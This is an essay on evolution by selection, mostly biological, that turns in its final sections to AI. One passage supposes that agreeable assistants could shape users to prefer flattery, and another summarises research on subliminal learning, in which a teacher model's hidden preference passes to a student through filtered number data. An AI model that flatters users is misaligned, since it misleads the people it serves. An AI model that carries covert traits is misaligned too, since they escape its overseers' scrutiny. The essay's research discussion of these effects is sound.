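Selection can act on the trunks of a quaking aspen grove, even if they all share one root system, as long as some trunks send up more new trunks than others and pass on whatever helps them do so. A grove may have hundreds or thousands of trunks, and they are not quite identical genetically. Cells in distant parts of the grove may have had no common ancestor for thousands of years, and mutations have accumulated since. Some botanists say that a new trunk is only growth, not reproduction, because it has the same genes as the old ones. In 1977 Daniel Janzen extended this idea to dandelions, whose seeds can be clones of the parent. He described all the dandelions from one fertilization as parts of a very large tree without a trunk. But this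 idea implies that bacteria don't reproduce when they divide, unless they mutate as they do so, and bacteria plainly evolve.

One could say that only the buffalo reproduce when a herd grows and splits in two, but by the same reasoning, only cells reproduce when a woman has a child. The three measures explain why the comparison sounds wrong. Even a small herd that breaks away contains many animals with different genes, nearly all of them can breed, and none depends on the others as a liver depends on a heart. Selection among herds is possible if herds differ and their daughter herds resemble them, but it is a poor way to build anything complicated. A honeybee colony is a much better candidate because its workers leave most reproduction to the queen and the drones.

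Cultural items, such as stories and recipes, rely on people to reproduce them, much as viruses rely on cells. Godfrey-Smith calls such things scaffolded reproducers. They can still evolve by selection. HIV, for example, contributes none of its own material to its offspring but evolves very quickly. But Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, note that lineages in paradigm cases of selection branch like a tree, whereas companies borrow ideas from competitors as well as predecessors. This mixing makes it harder to say which item is the offspring of which.

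Cultural change can also occur without selection. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) explain much of cultural change by "attraction", which involves selection only in some circumstances. If everyone who retells a long story shortens it, stories become shorter even when people retell all versions equally often. In that case, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the whole change appears in the second term. Cultural items therefore range from marginal to fairly good examples of evolution by selection, depending on how people copy them.

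Selection can be strong even in a marginal population. Sterelny's example is the bullhorn acacia, which houses and feeds ants that drive off plant-eaters. Much of what selection has built here involves both the ants and the tree, which together are not a clear individual. Clarke (2013) lists six properties that biologists have used to define individuals, including bottlenecks and immune responses, and argues that they identify different things as individuals. Prieto goes further in *Individuality and Selection Redux* and argues that selection can act on something that is not an individual. The acacia example supports that view, although ants and acacias are each fairly clear Darwinian populations on their own.

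### How a body limits selection among its cells

Multicellular organisms began when cells that had reproduced separately stayed together after dividing. The features that help a body reproduce as a unit also reduce selection among its cells, so the cells become partly "de-Darwinized", in Godfrey-Smith's term.

A one-cell bottleneck, in which each body grows from a single cell, reduces the differences among the body's cells. Suppose half the cells in a large population are cheats, which divide faster at the expense of the body they live in. If each body grows from one cell, it starts with either all cheats or none, so all the initial variation is between bodies, and bodies without cheats do better. If each body grows from *n* cells chosen at random, on average only 1/*n* of the variation is between bodies and the rest is within them. With ten founding cells, nine tenths of the variation is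 within bodies, where selection favors cheats. Mutations can still produce cheats later, but in bodies that each started from one non-cheat cell, they have to arise anew each time.

A separate germ line reduces what a cell can gain by multiplying at the body's expense, because even a very successful cell outside that line usually leaves no descendants after the body dies. Cells' dependence on one another for food and oxygen also limits cheating, since they cannot do well for long if the organs around them fail.

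When these controls are weak, selection at the two levels can favour opposite outcomes for a long time. Lewontin describes a mutation in the mould *Aspergillus* that affects particles outside the cell nucleus. The abnormal particles suppress the normal ones and spread inside a fungus, but a fungus with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles favours the mutation and selection among fungi opposes it, so neither type disappears. Lewontin counts three levels of selection in mice. Certain genes get into more than their fair share of successful sperm, but males with two copies are sterile, and a small population in which everyone has two copies dies out.

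Bodies suppress some kinds of selection among their cells but depend on others. The immune system produces cells that make many different antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies fit an invading microbe multiply faster than the rest. This variation and selection takes days instead of millennia. It benefits the body because selection among bodies shaped the conditions under which immune cells multiply.

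In a few cases, cells have escaped these controls altogether. Most cancers die with their host, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes tumours that spread from one animal to another in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. The tumour cells descend from the body cells of animals that died long ago. They have continued to mutate and compete, and are now Darwinian populations in their own right.

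A lineage of cheats can also become part of a new individual. Rainey reports experiments with microbes in which mutant cells exploited simple groups of other cells. Under some conditions, the mutants also helped the groups spread, much as eggs and sperm help an animal reproduce, so germ lines might have begun as lineages of cheats.

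## Selection among things that last but do not reproduce

Something like selection also happens to things that do not reproduce, such as grains of sand. Granite usually contains more feldspar than quartz, yet much beach sand is mostly quartz, because feldspar breaks down faster. The biologist Leigh Van Valen regarded this sorting as a form of natural selection, as Dussault and Bouchard (2025) mention in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*.

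Persistence selection is the sorting of things by how long they last, without reproduction. Some philosophers count it as natural selection and others as mere sorting.

### A thousand systems

Take 1,000 systems that never reproduce, such as machines or buildings. Half have a 10% chance of failing each year, and half have a 1% chance. On average, the numbers fall like this:

| Year | Fragile systems | Durable systems | Durable share |
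|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 20 | 61 | 409 | 87% |
| 100 | 0 | 183 | Nearly 100% |
| 500 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

Each year the ratio of durable to fragile systems grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, as it would if the durable ones left 10% more offspring. Over the first 20 years, the surviving systems' average chance of failing in the coming year drops from 5.5% to 2.2%, even though no system has changed and no new design has appeared.

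If the durable systems reproduced, they would become more numerous, and the next improvement would have more places to occur. Because they do not reproduce, their number falls every year. This is why Godfrey-Smith treats such collections as marginal cases at best. Okasha compares them to atoms that decay at different rates and thinks this kind of selection will not lead to adaptations.

For these thousand systems, "mere sorting" seems the better description. The answer is less obvious if the survivors can change.

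### Survivors that keep changing

Suppose that each of 1,000 systems starts with a 20% chance of failing per century. At the start of every century, a random alteration either halves or doubles that chance, with equal probability, and the system keeps the alteration. After two centuries, about 544 systems are left. About 214 of them have had their chance of failing halved twice, to 5% per century, which none had at the start. These systems make up 39% of the survivors, but would make up only 25% of the total if no system had failed.

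Selection can favour a series of improvements within single long lives, but only if there are a great many such lives. Only about one system in a thousand would get ten improvements in a row, and each further improvement halves that fraction. A reproducing population avoids this problem because its improved members multiply. A system that lasts but does not reproduce is unlikely to become very complicated unless something makes useful changes more common than they are here. In a living system, ordinary selection among the organisms inside it might do that.

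### Groves, termites and ecosystems

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard thinks biologists have paid too much attention to reproduction. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), he proposes measuring fitness by how long a lineage persists compared with others. The idea came partly from clonal plants. Pando, a quaking aspen clone in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks and is probably between 12,000 and 37,000 years old. A trunk lives for about 110 years on average, but the roots keep sending up new ones, so counting Pando's seedlings would miss most of its success.

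In 2014 Bouchard extended this view to communities of different species, using the example of termites and the fungus they farm, which helps them digest plant material. Because termites and fungi have separate ancestors, Bouchard does not count them as one population, but he argues that the community can still evolve as an individual. To do so, it needs variation that affects how long it persists, but that variation need not be among members of a population.

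These cases show that the number of offspring can be a poor measure of success, but they are weaker evidence that evolution can occur without reproduction. Pando's roots produce new trunks, its cells divide, and the termites and fungi reproduce, so ordinary selection could have produced most of what helps these systems last.

Long-lived organisms can also accumulate damage. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010) found in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* that male sexual fitness in trembling aspen declines significantly as a clone ages. Harmful mutations are a likely cause. A mutation that damages pollen does not necessarily shorten the life of a clone that spreads through its roots, so persistence selection would do little to remove it.

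Even if ecosystems evolve by persisting, ecologists may not be referring to that process when they say that bees have the function of pollinating flowers. Dussault and Bouchard argue that ecologists are usually explaining how an ecosystem keeps working, not why it contains bees. They therefore define a species' function by its tendency to help the ecosystem persist, whereas Garson's account refers to past retention.

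### Can one planet evolve by surviving?

In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings form a system which tends to keep the Earth suitable for life. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle was an early critic. Selection can improve temperature control in mammals because those that regulate their temperature badly leave fewer young. The Earth has no young and does not compete in a population of similar planets. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, accept that it is therefore not a Darwinian individual, but argue that it could still be an organism.

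Doolittle later became more sympathetic, and in 2014 he argued that survival alone might select for a Gaia. If many planets have life, some of their biospheres will happen to acquire features that help them last, and the longer a biosphere lasts, the more time it has to acquire others. Very old biospheres should therefore have more stabilizing features than chance or selection among their organisms alone would produce.

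He gives the example of bacteria passing genes to one another through viruses and small pieces of DNA called plasmids. This probably evolved because it helped the viruses and plasmids spread, but it also lets bacteria adapt quickly to drastic changes, which helps keep nutrients circulating. Biospheres with some form of gene exchange should therefore last longer, even if it did not evolve for that reason. The example suggests how a biosphere could acquire complicated parts without reproducing. Selection among its members would build the parts, and biospheres whose parts helped them last would be more likely to remain.

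In *Alternative mechanisms for Gaia*, Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) tested the general idea with a simple model. Biospheres that could acquire helpful adaptations by chance were more likely to survive than those whose survival depended only on luck. Adding environmental feedback sometimes helped them and sometimes hindered them. The model shows that the process can work among many biospheres, but we have only one to observe.

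To answer this objection, Doolittle imagines tracing a single bacterium's ancestors back through many useful mutations. The history of how it acquired them would include only winners, so perhaps the losers are not needed. He acknowledges that this is the most contestable part of his case. The losers don't appear in that history, but they help explain why it was likely to happen. A series of rare improvements is to be expected among billions of competing bacteria but would be astonishingly lucky in a single line of cells.

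We also couldn't have found ourselves on a planet where life had died out. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who support the Gaia hypothesis, write in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that selection by survival in its simplest form amounts to little more than this observation. They think it can explain more if the surviving things also change. They see no point in arguing over whether to call the process Darwinian, since the name doesn't affect whether the explanation is right.

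Sequential selection acts on the successive states of one planet, so it doesn't require many planets. When organisms make their surroundings unstable, extinctions follow and the system reorganizes. An arrangement lasts if its organisms happen to keep their surroundings stable. The planet will therefore spend most of its history in stable states, which give it time to acquire further stabilizing features. This seems to fit the Earth better, although some life has to survive each round of extinctions for the process to continue.

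### Cycles that recruit new species

In 2018, Doolittle and the philosopher Andrew Inkpen suggested that what persists may be a pattern of interaction rather than a particular group of organisms. They called this idea "It's the song, not the singer". A song can outlive its first singers if new people learn it.

The nitrogen cycle is an example. Some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, others turn ammonia into nitrite and nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into gas. If the species that uses ammonia dies out, ammonia builds up. Any other microbe that can live on it then has plenty of food, so a replacement tends to take over that step of the cycle.

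This explains how a cycle can keep its form while its members change. It is less clear that selection acts on the cycle itself. The replacement microbe spreads because it gains energy from ammonia, whether or not the rest of the cycle continues. Showing selection among cycles would require different versions of the cycle, some of which lasted longer or recruited more microbes because of how they were organized.

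In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle accepts that Gaia does not meet Lewontin's conditions and considers several ways of extending them, such as counting differential persistence as well as differential reproduction. Under a broad enough definition, Gaia can evolve by natural selection, but showing that it did would still require evidence.

### A law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) apply the idea of persistence much more widely. They see a common pattern in stars, minerals and living things, in which many parts combine in many ways and some combinations last longer than others. For example, about 20 kinds of mineral condensed around ageing stars, while the Earth now has more than 5,900.

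"On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems" (Wong et al., 2023) distinguishes three sources of selection. Some things, such as crystals, last because they are hard to break down. Others, such as stars and organisms, last by using energy. For the third source, the paper proposes that selection favours systems that can keep developing new functions.

They measure the result with "functional information", a quantity that the biologist Jack Szostak and colleagues had introduced. It has the same formula as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, log₂(1/share), but here the share is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as a given one. For example, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible RNA sequences ten letters long. If 1,024 of them bind to some molecule at least as well as a particular sequence does, that sequence has 10 bits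 of functional information. A sequence that binds better than all the others has 20 bits.

Wong and colleagues propose a law that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for some function. The law holds for the thousand unchanging systems. If only two designs are possible, the durable one has 1 bit of functional information for the function of lasting and the fragile one has 0. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.87 bits in 20 years and can never exceed 1. So functional information can increase even when no new designs appear.

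The law is more interesting when new configurations keep appearing, but also much harder to test. Calculating functional information requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs, which Wong and colleagues say is not currently feasible for most complex systems. In a 2007 simulation by Szostak and Robert Hazen, one of the law's proposers, functional information rose as computer algorithms evolved by mutation (Quanta Magazine, 2025). But those algorithms reproduced, so the result is weak evidence that the law applies to stars and minerals.

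Wong and colleagues also suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan, where sunlight breaks down methane in the air and releases hydrogen. If acetylene on the surface forms graphene, a sheet of carbon that holds hydrogen well, the stored hydrogen might react to make new methane and so help the atmosphere last. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for the graphene. But graphene might form there for ordinary chemical reasons, so the test would also have to show that the graphene's effect on the atmosphere helps explain why there is so much of it.

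### Tapeworms and other objections

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch rejects the whole project. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he accuses its supporters of assuming that natural selection constantly favors greater complexity, when much of the evidence suggests the opposite. The biologist Jerry Coyne, discussing the paper on the blog Why Evolution Is True (2025), gives the example of tapeworms, which have lost their digestive systems and many of their sense organs. Coyne also quotes Lynch's complaint that the law lacks useful definitions of function and information.

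Wong and colleagues allow that a system may lose some functions while its functional information increases for the function under selection, so tapeworms do not refute their law. But this allowance makes the law hard to refute. If an animal gains an organ, the law's supporters can point to what the organ does, and if it loses one, they can point to the energy saved. Unless they choose the function and the measure in advance, they can fit the law to almost any outcome.

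Lynch also argues that some complexity arises because selection is weak. After a gene is duplicated, for example, each copy may lose a different part of the original function, so that the organism now needs both. In a small population, drift can spread such changes even if they bring no benefit. The organism would then be more complex by gene count, even though selection had not favoured the increase.

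Meredith Root-Bernstein objected in 2024 that simple organisms remain extremely common and that "selection for" is a misleading phrase. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) deny that they imagine an agent steering nature towards a goal. They add that bacteria look simple partly because people consider each cell in isolation, although most bacteria live in communities that share nutrients and divide up work. This is a fair point about bacteria, but it moves the claim from the organism to the community, where functional information is even harder to calculate.

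### A description rather than a new process

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, defend a more modest version of the idea. They use "selection for function" to describe how some arrangements outlast others, and deny that it is a new evolutionary process. They think the concept is most useful where reproduction is absent or hard to identify, as in the chemistry that came before life.

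On the early Earth, stable networks of molecules might have lasted long enough for some of them to start copying themselves. Until then, they would not have faced an error threshold in the usual sense, because they were not copying anything. Thomas and colleagues cite experiments in which mixtures of molecules were repeatedly wetted and dried and kept some of their patterns from one cycle to the next without replicating. But they accept that persistence produces cumulative change only if something keeps supplying new variants. The first replicators may instead have been fragile and spread only because they copied themselves quickly.

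Their biological examples are less helpful for judging what persistence can do alone. Many plants produce some seeds that stay dormant for years. Suppose good years alternate with droughts, and a seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a drought. If all the seeds sprout at once, the first drought wipes out the line. If half stay dormant and survive each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by 2.5 in a good year and by 0.5 in a drought, so it grows by a quarter every two years. Ordinary natural selection can therefore favour dormancy. Thomas and colleagues agree, but think their description draws attention to how dormancy steadies the population.

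They say much the same about biofilms, which are layers of microbes held together by a shared coating that helps protect them from antibiotics, and about tumours whose cells help one another survive. In both, the cells reproduce even if the whole does not. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework does not suit a unique entity such as the biosphere, although they list Gaia among its applications in a table comparing it with other theories. The restriction makes more sense than the listing, because the framework compares several coexisting arrangements and there is only one biosphere.

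### Stars and salmon

Persistence selection can help explain why so many things around us recover from disturbances. If fusion in the core of a star like the Sun slows, gravity squeezes and heats the core until fusion speeds up again. Stars with this kind of balance last a very long time, so we see many of them. Nagel would probably not have called them goal-directed, because the laws of physics link the disturbance to the response, as they do for a marble in a bowl.

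An ecosystem whose members evolve could acquire more elaborate ways of persisting. Persistence selection might then explain why surviving ecosystems tend to keep their conditions steady. But those conditions would be ones that help the ecosystem last, and most of the mechanisms that maintain them would come from selection among organisms that reproduce.

Many goals that organisms pursue shorten their lives. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river to spawn, and dies soon afterwards. A process that sorted salmon only by how long they lived would favour those that stayed at sea.

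## How organisms change the selection that acts on them

Many of the examples so far present the environment as a test that organisms pass or fail. Streptomycin kills some bacteria and not others, whatever the bacteria do. The prisoner's dilemma was an exception because the organisms were part of one another's environment. Richard Lewontin thought such cases were closer to the norm.

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, write the usual picture as two equations, in which *O* is the state of the organisms and *E* the state of their environment:

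d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

Organisms change in a way that depends on what they are like and on their surroundings, while the surroundings change only through processes of their own, such as weather and erosion. Levins and Lewontin replace the second equation with

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*).

Now the environment depends on the organisms too, so we can't work out its history first and then ask how the organisms responded.

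Sea lions descend from land carnivores that didn't need to catch fish or hold their breath. Water probably mattered only slightly to these ancestors at first. Any change that helped them in the water let them spend more effort there, which made swimming more important and favoured further changes to their limbs. A species can also make its surroundings worse for itself. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their seedlings can't grow beneath them, so hardwoods replace them.

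If this is right, a population can change its own fitness landscape as it adapts. But Levins and Lewontin go too far when they conclude that organisms construct every aspect of their environment. Insects, birds and bats evolved wings separately, which is easiest to explain if air poses some of the same problems for anything that flies. Levins and Lewontin admit that their view needs another explanation for such cases, but they do not supply one.

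### Niche construction and ecological inheritance

The biologist John Odling-Smee named this activity niche construction in 1988. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, use the term for all the ways in which organisms modify their own or each other's niches, including by choosing where to live. This definition is broad, since every organism affects its surroundings. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, describe a more useful test, which requires that an organism significantly change its environment and that the change alter the selection on some population. To show that this affected evolution, a researcher must also find that the population evolved in response. Laland and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this response for many nests and burrows.

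Some of the changes organisms make to their environment outlast them and alter the selection acting on their descendants. Odling-Smee and his colleagues call these altered selection pressures an ecological inheritance. Earthworms in temperate grassland eat up to 90 tons of soil per hectare per year, and over many generations they greatly change its structure and chemistry. They evolved from animals that lived in water, and they still have the kidneys of freshwater animals and produce a lot of urine. They manage on land largely because they have changed the soil to suit their bodies, by digging tunnels, secreting mucus and dragging leaves underground, all of which help them control their water and salt.

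A spider's web, by contrast, may not last a day. It can still affect selection because each new spider inherits genes for building one, but the web itself isn't part of an ecological inheritance.

Ecological inheritance is more like inheriting a farm than inheriting genes, because the soil is passed on without being copied. An earthworm can also benefit, at any age, from soil that unrelated neighbours improved.

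The delay between making a change and feeling its effects can matter a great deal. Suppose that soil quality runs from 0 to 1, that nine tenths of it carries over from each generation to the next, and that the remaining tenth depends on the share of worms that dig, *x*:

*R*′ = 0.9*R* + 0.1*x*.

Suppose also that a second trait is an advantage only when *R* is above 0.5. If the soil starts at 0 and every worm begins to dig, *R* reaches 0.47 after six generations and 0.52 after seven. Selection therefore opposes the second trait for several generations after digging has become universal. If the worms stop digging once *R* is close to 1, selection continues to favour the trait for about six more generations. Models of niche construction produce both kinds of lag.

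### Beaver dams and the extended phenotype

Richard Dawkins argued in 1982 that a gene's effects extend beyond the body of the animal that carries it. A beaver's dam is an adaptation outside the beaver's body, part of what he called its extended phenotype. Genes for building better dams spread if the dams help the beavers that carry those genes, just as genes for better teeth do.

Laland and colleagues accept this but think it leaves out much of what a dam does. The pond also alters selection on genes unrelated to building, such as those that affect social behaviour or resistance to disease, and it can continue to do so after the builders have died.

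Niche construction also doesn't have to come from an adaptation. Some snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside limestone, and they swallow rock to reach them. According to Odling-Smee and his colleagues, the snails turn about a ton of rock per hectare into soil each year. The soil isn't part of their extended phenotype, because it is a by-product of feeding. But it affects the whole desert ecosystem and could well alter selection on the plants that grow there.

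### Milk and the people who can digest it

Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals, including most people, stop making lactase after weaning. Some adults keep making it because they carry at least one copy of a genetic variant near the lactase gene. This trait, called lactase persistence, is the standard example of human niche construction.

Herding came before the genetic variant for lactase persistence became common in Europe. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) traces milk use through about 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 sites. Europeans used milk widely from the Neolithic, when farming spread, but very few of them, if any, could have carried the variant then. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) cites ancient DNA in which the variant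 was very rare or absent among early Neolithic central Europeans. According to *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe*, the variant was absent from Europe until herders from the Eurasian Steppe arrived in the Bronze Age.

People used milk for thousands of years before many of them could digest it as adults. They may have fermented it, which removes some of the lactose, or drunk only a little. This makes it harder to explain why the variant eventually spread. Fresh milk may cause nothing worse than discomfort or diarrhoea in a healthy adult without the variant. The pottery study proposes that these effects became dangerous during famines or where infections were common. Signs of such conditions, including swings in population and dense settlement, explain the variant's spread better than the amount of milk people used. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000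 years of natural selection in Europe* suggests instead that the advantage was calcium, because selection seems to have acted on genes related to vitamin D in the same period.

The dates are also uncertain. *Leveraging ancient DNA* finds signs of selection on the variant only in the historical period, while *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* infers that selection was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. With generations of 25 years, the weakening would have begun around 500 BC.

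If people who could drink fresh milk then kept more animals, selection for the variant would strengthen, completing the loop in Lewontin's equations. This last step is the hardest to detect because milk was already widely used before the variant became common.

Dairying does not always lead to lactase persistence, even in South Asia, which produces more milk than any other region. Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, analysed about 8,000 present-day and ancient genomes from the region. In most groups, the share of Steppe ancestry almost completely accounts for how common the lactase persistence variant is, as we would expect if migrants brought the variant and selection did little afterwards. The exceptions were the only two herding peoples in the data, the Toda of South India and the Gujjar of Pakistan. About 89% of the Toda and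 90% of the Gujjar have lactase persistence, against under 7% of South Indians overall. Both groups also have more Steppe ancestry around the lactase gene than in the rest of their genomes, which points to strong selection. But *Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy food and mostly lack the trait. A changed environment makes some variants useful, but the size of the benefit depends on what else people do, such as making yogurt.

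### Is niche construction an evolutionary process?

In 1992, the biologist George Williams insisted that organisms adapt to their environments and "never vice versa". Laland and Sterelny (2006) quote this remark as typical of the view they oppose. Odling-Smee and his colleagues called niche construction the second major participant in evolution, after natural selection. In 2004, Dawkins wanted biologists to stop using the term "niche construction".

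In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), Kevin Laland and four sceptics of his view tried to settle the matter by writing a paper together. They agreed that organisms change their surroundings and that this affects selection. The sceptics define an evolutionary process as something that changes how common genes are, and count four: selection, drift, mutation and migration. In their view, dairying changed the environment as a shift in climate might have done, and selection then changed how common genes were. Laland replied that this treats the most important cause as background. The amount of dairying responds to the population, whereas a climate usually does not. Genes for dairying were not spreading either, since no such genes exist.

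The two sides also disagreed about whether niche construction makes organisms fit their environments better. The sceptics pointed to parasites that compete for a host's resources and so kill it sooner. Laland thought niche construction must help the constructor on average, at least in the short term, because selection or learning would otherwise remove the behaviour. The sceptics have the stronger argument here, since Laland has to rely partly on selection to explain why the construction is useful.

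Odling-Smee and colleagues argue that the selection that produced dam-building acted in an environment that earlier organisms had already altered. The same argument applies to earlier selection, back to the origin of life. This is a good reason to study selection and niche construction together, but they have different roles, since selection sorts variants while niche construction affects which ones succeed.

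Laland also conceded that biologists could study any of these cases with standard theory, but he argued that they often hadn't. He said that thinking about niche construction had led researchers to model delays like the one in the soil example. He can be right about this even if the sceptics are right about the word "process".

### Whether organisms' goals steer evolution

Organisms sometimes act on their surroundings in pursuit of goals. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos learns to use cactus spines to get insects out from under bark. This probably favours a bill that can hold a tool rather than a long, sharp one like a woodpecker's. *Anolis* lizards move to warmer places when they are cold, and *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* explains that this partly protects them from selection for bodies that work better in the cold.

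So the goals of organisms can affect the direction of evolution. But the finch is trying to get an insect, not to evolve a new bill, and early herders wanted milk without knowing that lactase existed. The evolutionary result is a side effect and may be bad for the species. This does not give evolution itself a goal, because the finches' feeding does not correct evolution's course.

A breeder can make such corrections, though not always successfully. Levins and Lewontin imagine a researcher who breeds rats to be less aggressive, and measures aggression by how often a rat bites when a technician picks it up by the tail. If rats with sensitive tails bite more, the researcher may simply produce rats with less sensitive tails.

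### AI systems and the people who choose among them

Language models learn from large collections of text, which now include some text produced by earlier models. That text is part of the environment in which developers train later models, even when a different developer made the earlier ones, much as one worm's soil affects its neighbours. (Distillation, in which developers deliberately train one model on another's outputs, is closer to inheritance.) But a change in training data mainly alters what new models are like. In the Price equation, this would count as a change in copying, as when storytellers all shorten the same story. It alters selection only if it also affects which models people keep, for example because readers come to expect the style of earlier ones.

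AI systems could affect selection more directly by changing their users. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg describe a loop in which people train AI, which then shapes their behavior, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They think AI already influences people's careers and choice of partners, and that people may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

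Suppose that people who use an agreeable assistant gradually become less tolerant of one that contradicts them. Agreeable assistants would then gain users and also create more users who prefer them, even if no assistant had this goal. To meet Laland and his colleagues' test, researchers would have to show that assistants changed what their users wanted, that this change affected which assistants people chose, and that later assistants were different as a result. General evidence that AI influences people would establish only the first.

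### When a product becomes part of a new individual

A beaver's dam affects beavers but remains part of their surroundings. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that AI, by contrast, could combine with people into a single unit on which selection acts, as the two come to depend on each other. They compare this to the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe joined and began to reproduce as one.

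In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey asks how a lineage's own product, such as AI, could become part of a unit of selection, and describes three routes. First, AI systems might persist and be retrained without reproducing. They would then alter selection on people much as other kinds of niche construction do. Second, they might form lineages of their own that become partners of human lineages. Third, parents might pass AI systems to their children. On the second and third routes, a combination of human and AI could have offspring that resemble it, as selection on the combination requires.

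The third route needs no change to human biology. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a society that makes everyone carry an AI device and copies the algorithms on the parents' devices to their child's. Rainey calls such outside arrangements ecological scaffolding and illustrates them with an experiment on bacteria. Each of 60 small wells held a mixture of red and green cells. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the mixtures still contained both colours. When the researchers instead chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green cells took over completely. The mixtures could not reproduce by themselves, but the researchers' procedure let selection act on them as wholes.

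An obvious difficulty for people and AI is that they change at different speeds. A human generation lasts about 25 years, and few people keep any software that long. If a child replaces the inherited assistant several times before becoming a parent, little of it will reach the grandchildren. Differences between assistants would also have to affect how many children people have.

Companies may be a more plausible case because they don't depend on human generations. Rainey points out that they vary and compete but do not normally reproduce. If a company's routines and training methods were stored in an AI system, people could copy the system into a new firm, which would resemble the old one. Competition might favour the combinations of firm and AI system that produced such copies most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the system.

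Hochberg does not consider a merger of humans and AI unnatural or necessarily threatening, since many earlier transitions reduced the parts' independence but led to more stable forms of life. Rainey is less reassuring, noting that one of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. People would not be guaranteed the controlling role just because they made AI. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even if a human and an AI became one evolutionary individual, they would need further organization to share one mind.

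## What is copied among AI models, prompts and agents, and how faithfully

A new firm that copies an older firm's AI system could copy the model's weights, the system prompt, the scaffold around the model, or only the system's way of doing the work. These differ in how exactly they are copied, how variation enters and how much a copy costs, and therefore in how selection could act on them.

### Weights and their descendants

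A model's weights are stored in a file that is very easy to copy exactly. Variation arises when developers change the copy. They can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), quantize it (store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines), or merge its weights with those of one or more other models.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced such descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen children were fine-tuned and the rest were quantized. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep. Merged models, which have more than one parent, were much rarer than the other kinds. *Economies of Open Intelligence*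 (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models and 4% to quantized ones.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. A child had a different licence from its parent in 15% of cases and a different task in 23%. Two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes should make siblings less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent.

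Suppose that a trait has two possible values and each child changes it with probability *m*. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*, and two siblings match with probability

(1 − *m*)² + *m*².

The second figure is larger only if *m* is more than one half. So siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent only when most children in a family make the same change. On Hugging Face, child models tended to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes apparently against the terms of the parent's licence. Models that listed many languages tended to have children that listed only English, and children's descriptions were about half as long as their parents'.

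Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect market pressures or developers' habits. They may be right, but such trends do not require selection. Descriptions would get shorter if every developer trimmed them, just as stories do when every storyteller shortens them. Laufer and colleagues also did not compare weights, so their study cannot show how faithfully fine-tuned models inherit their parents' behaviour.

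### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from text that a teacher model produced, without receiving the teacher's weights, so each copy requires a training run. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the unexpected result that a student can learn more than the text contains, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues argued that, because the teacher and student started from the same weights, training the student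 to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can change its other answers too.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, students mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the same prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training.

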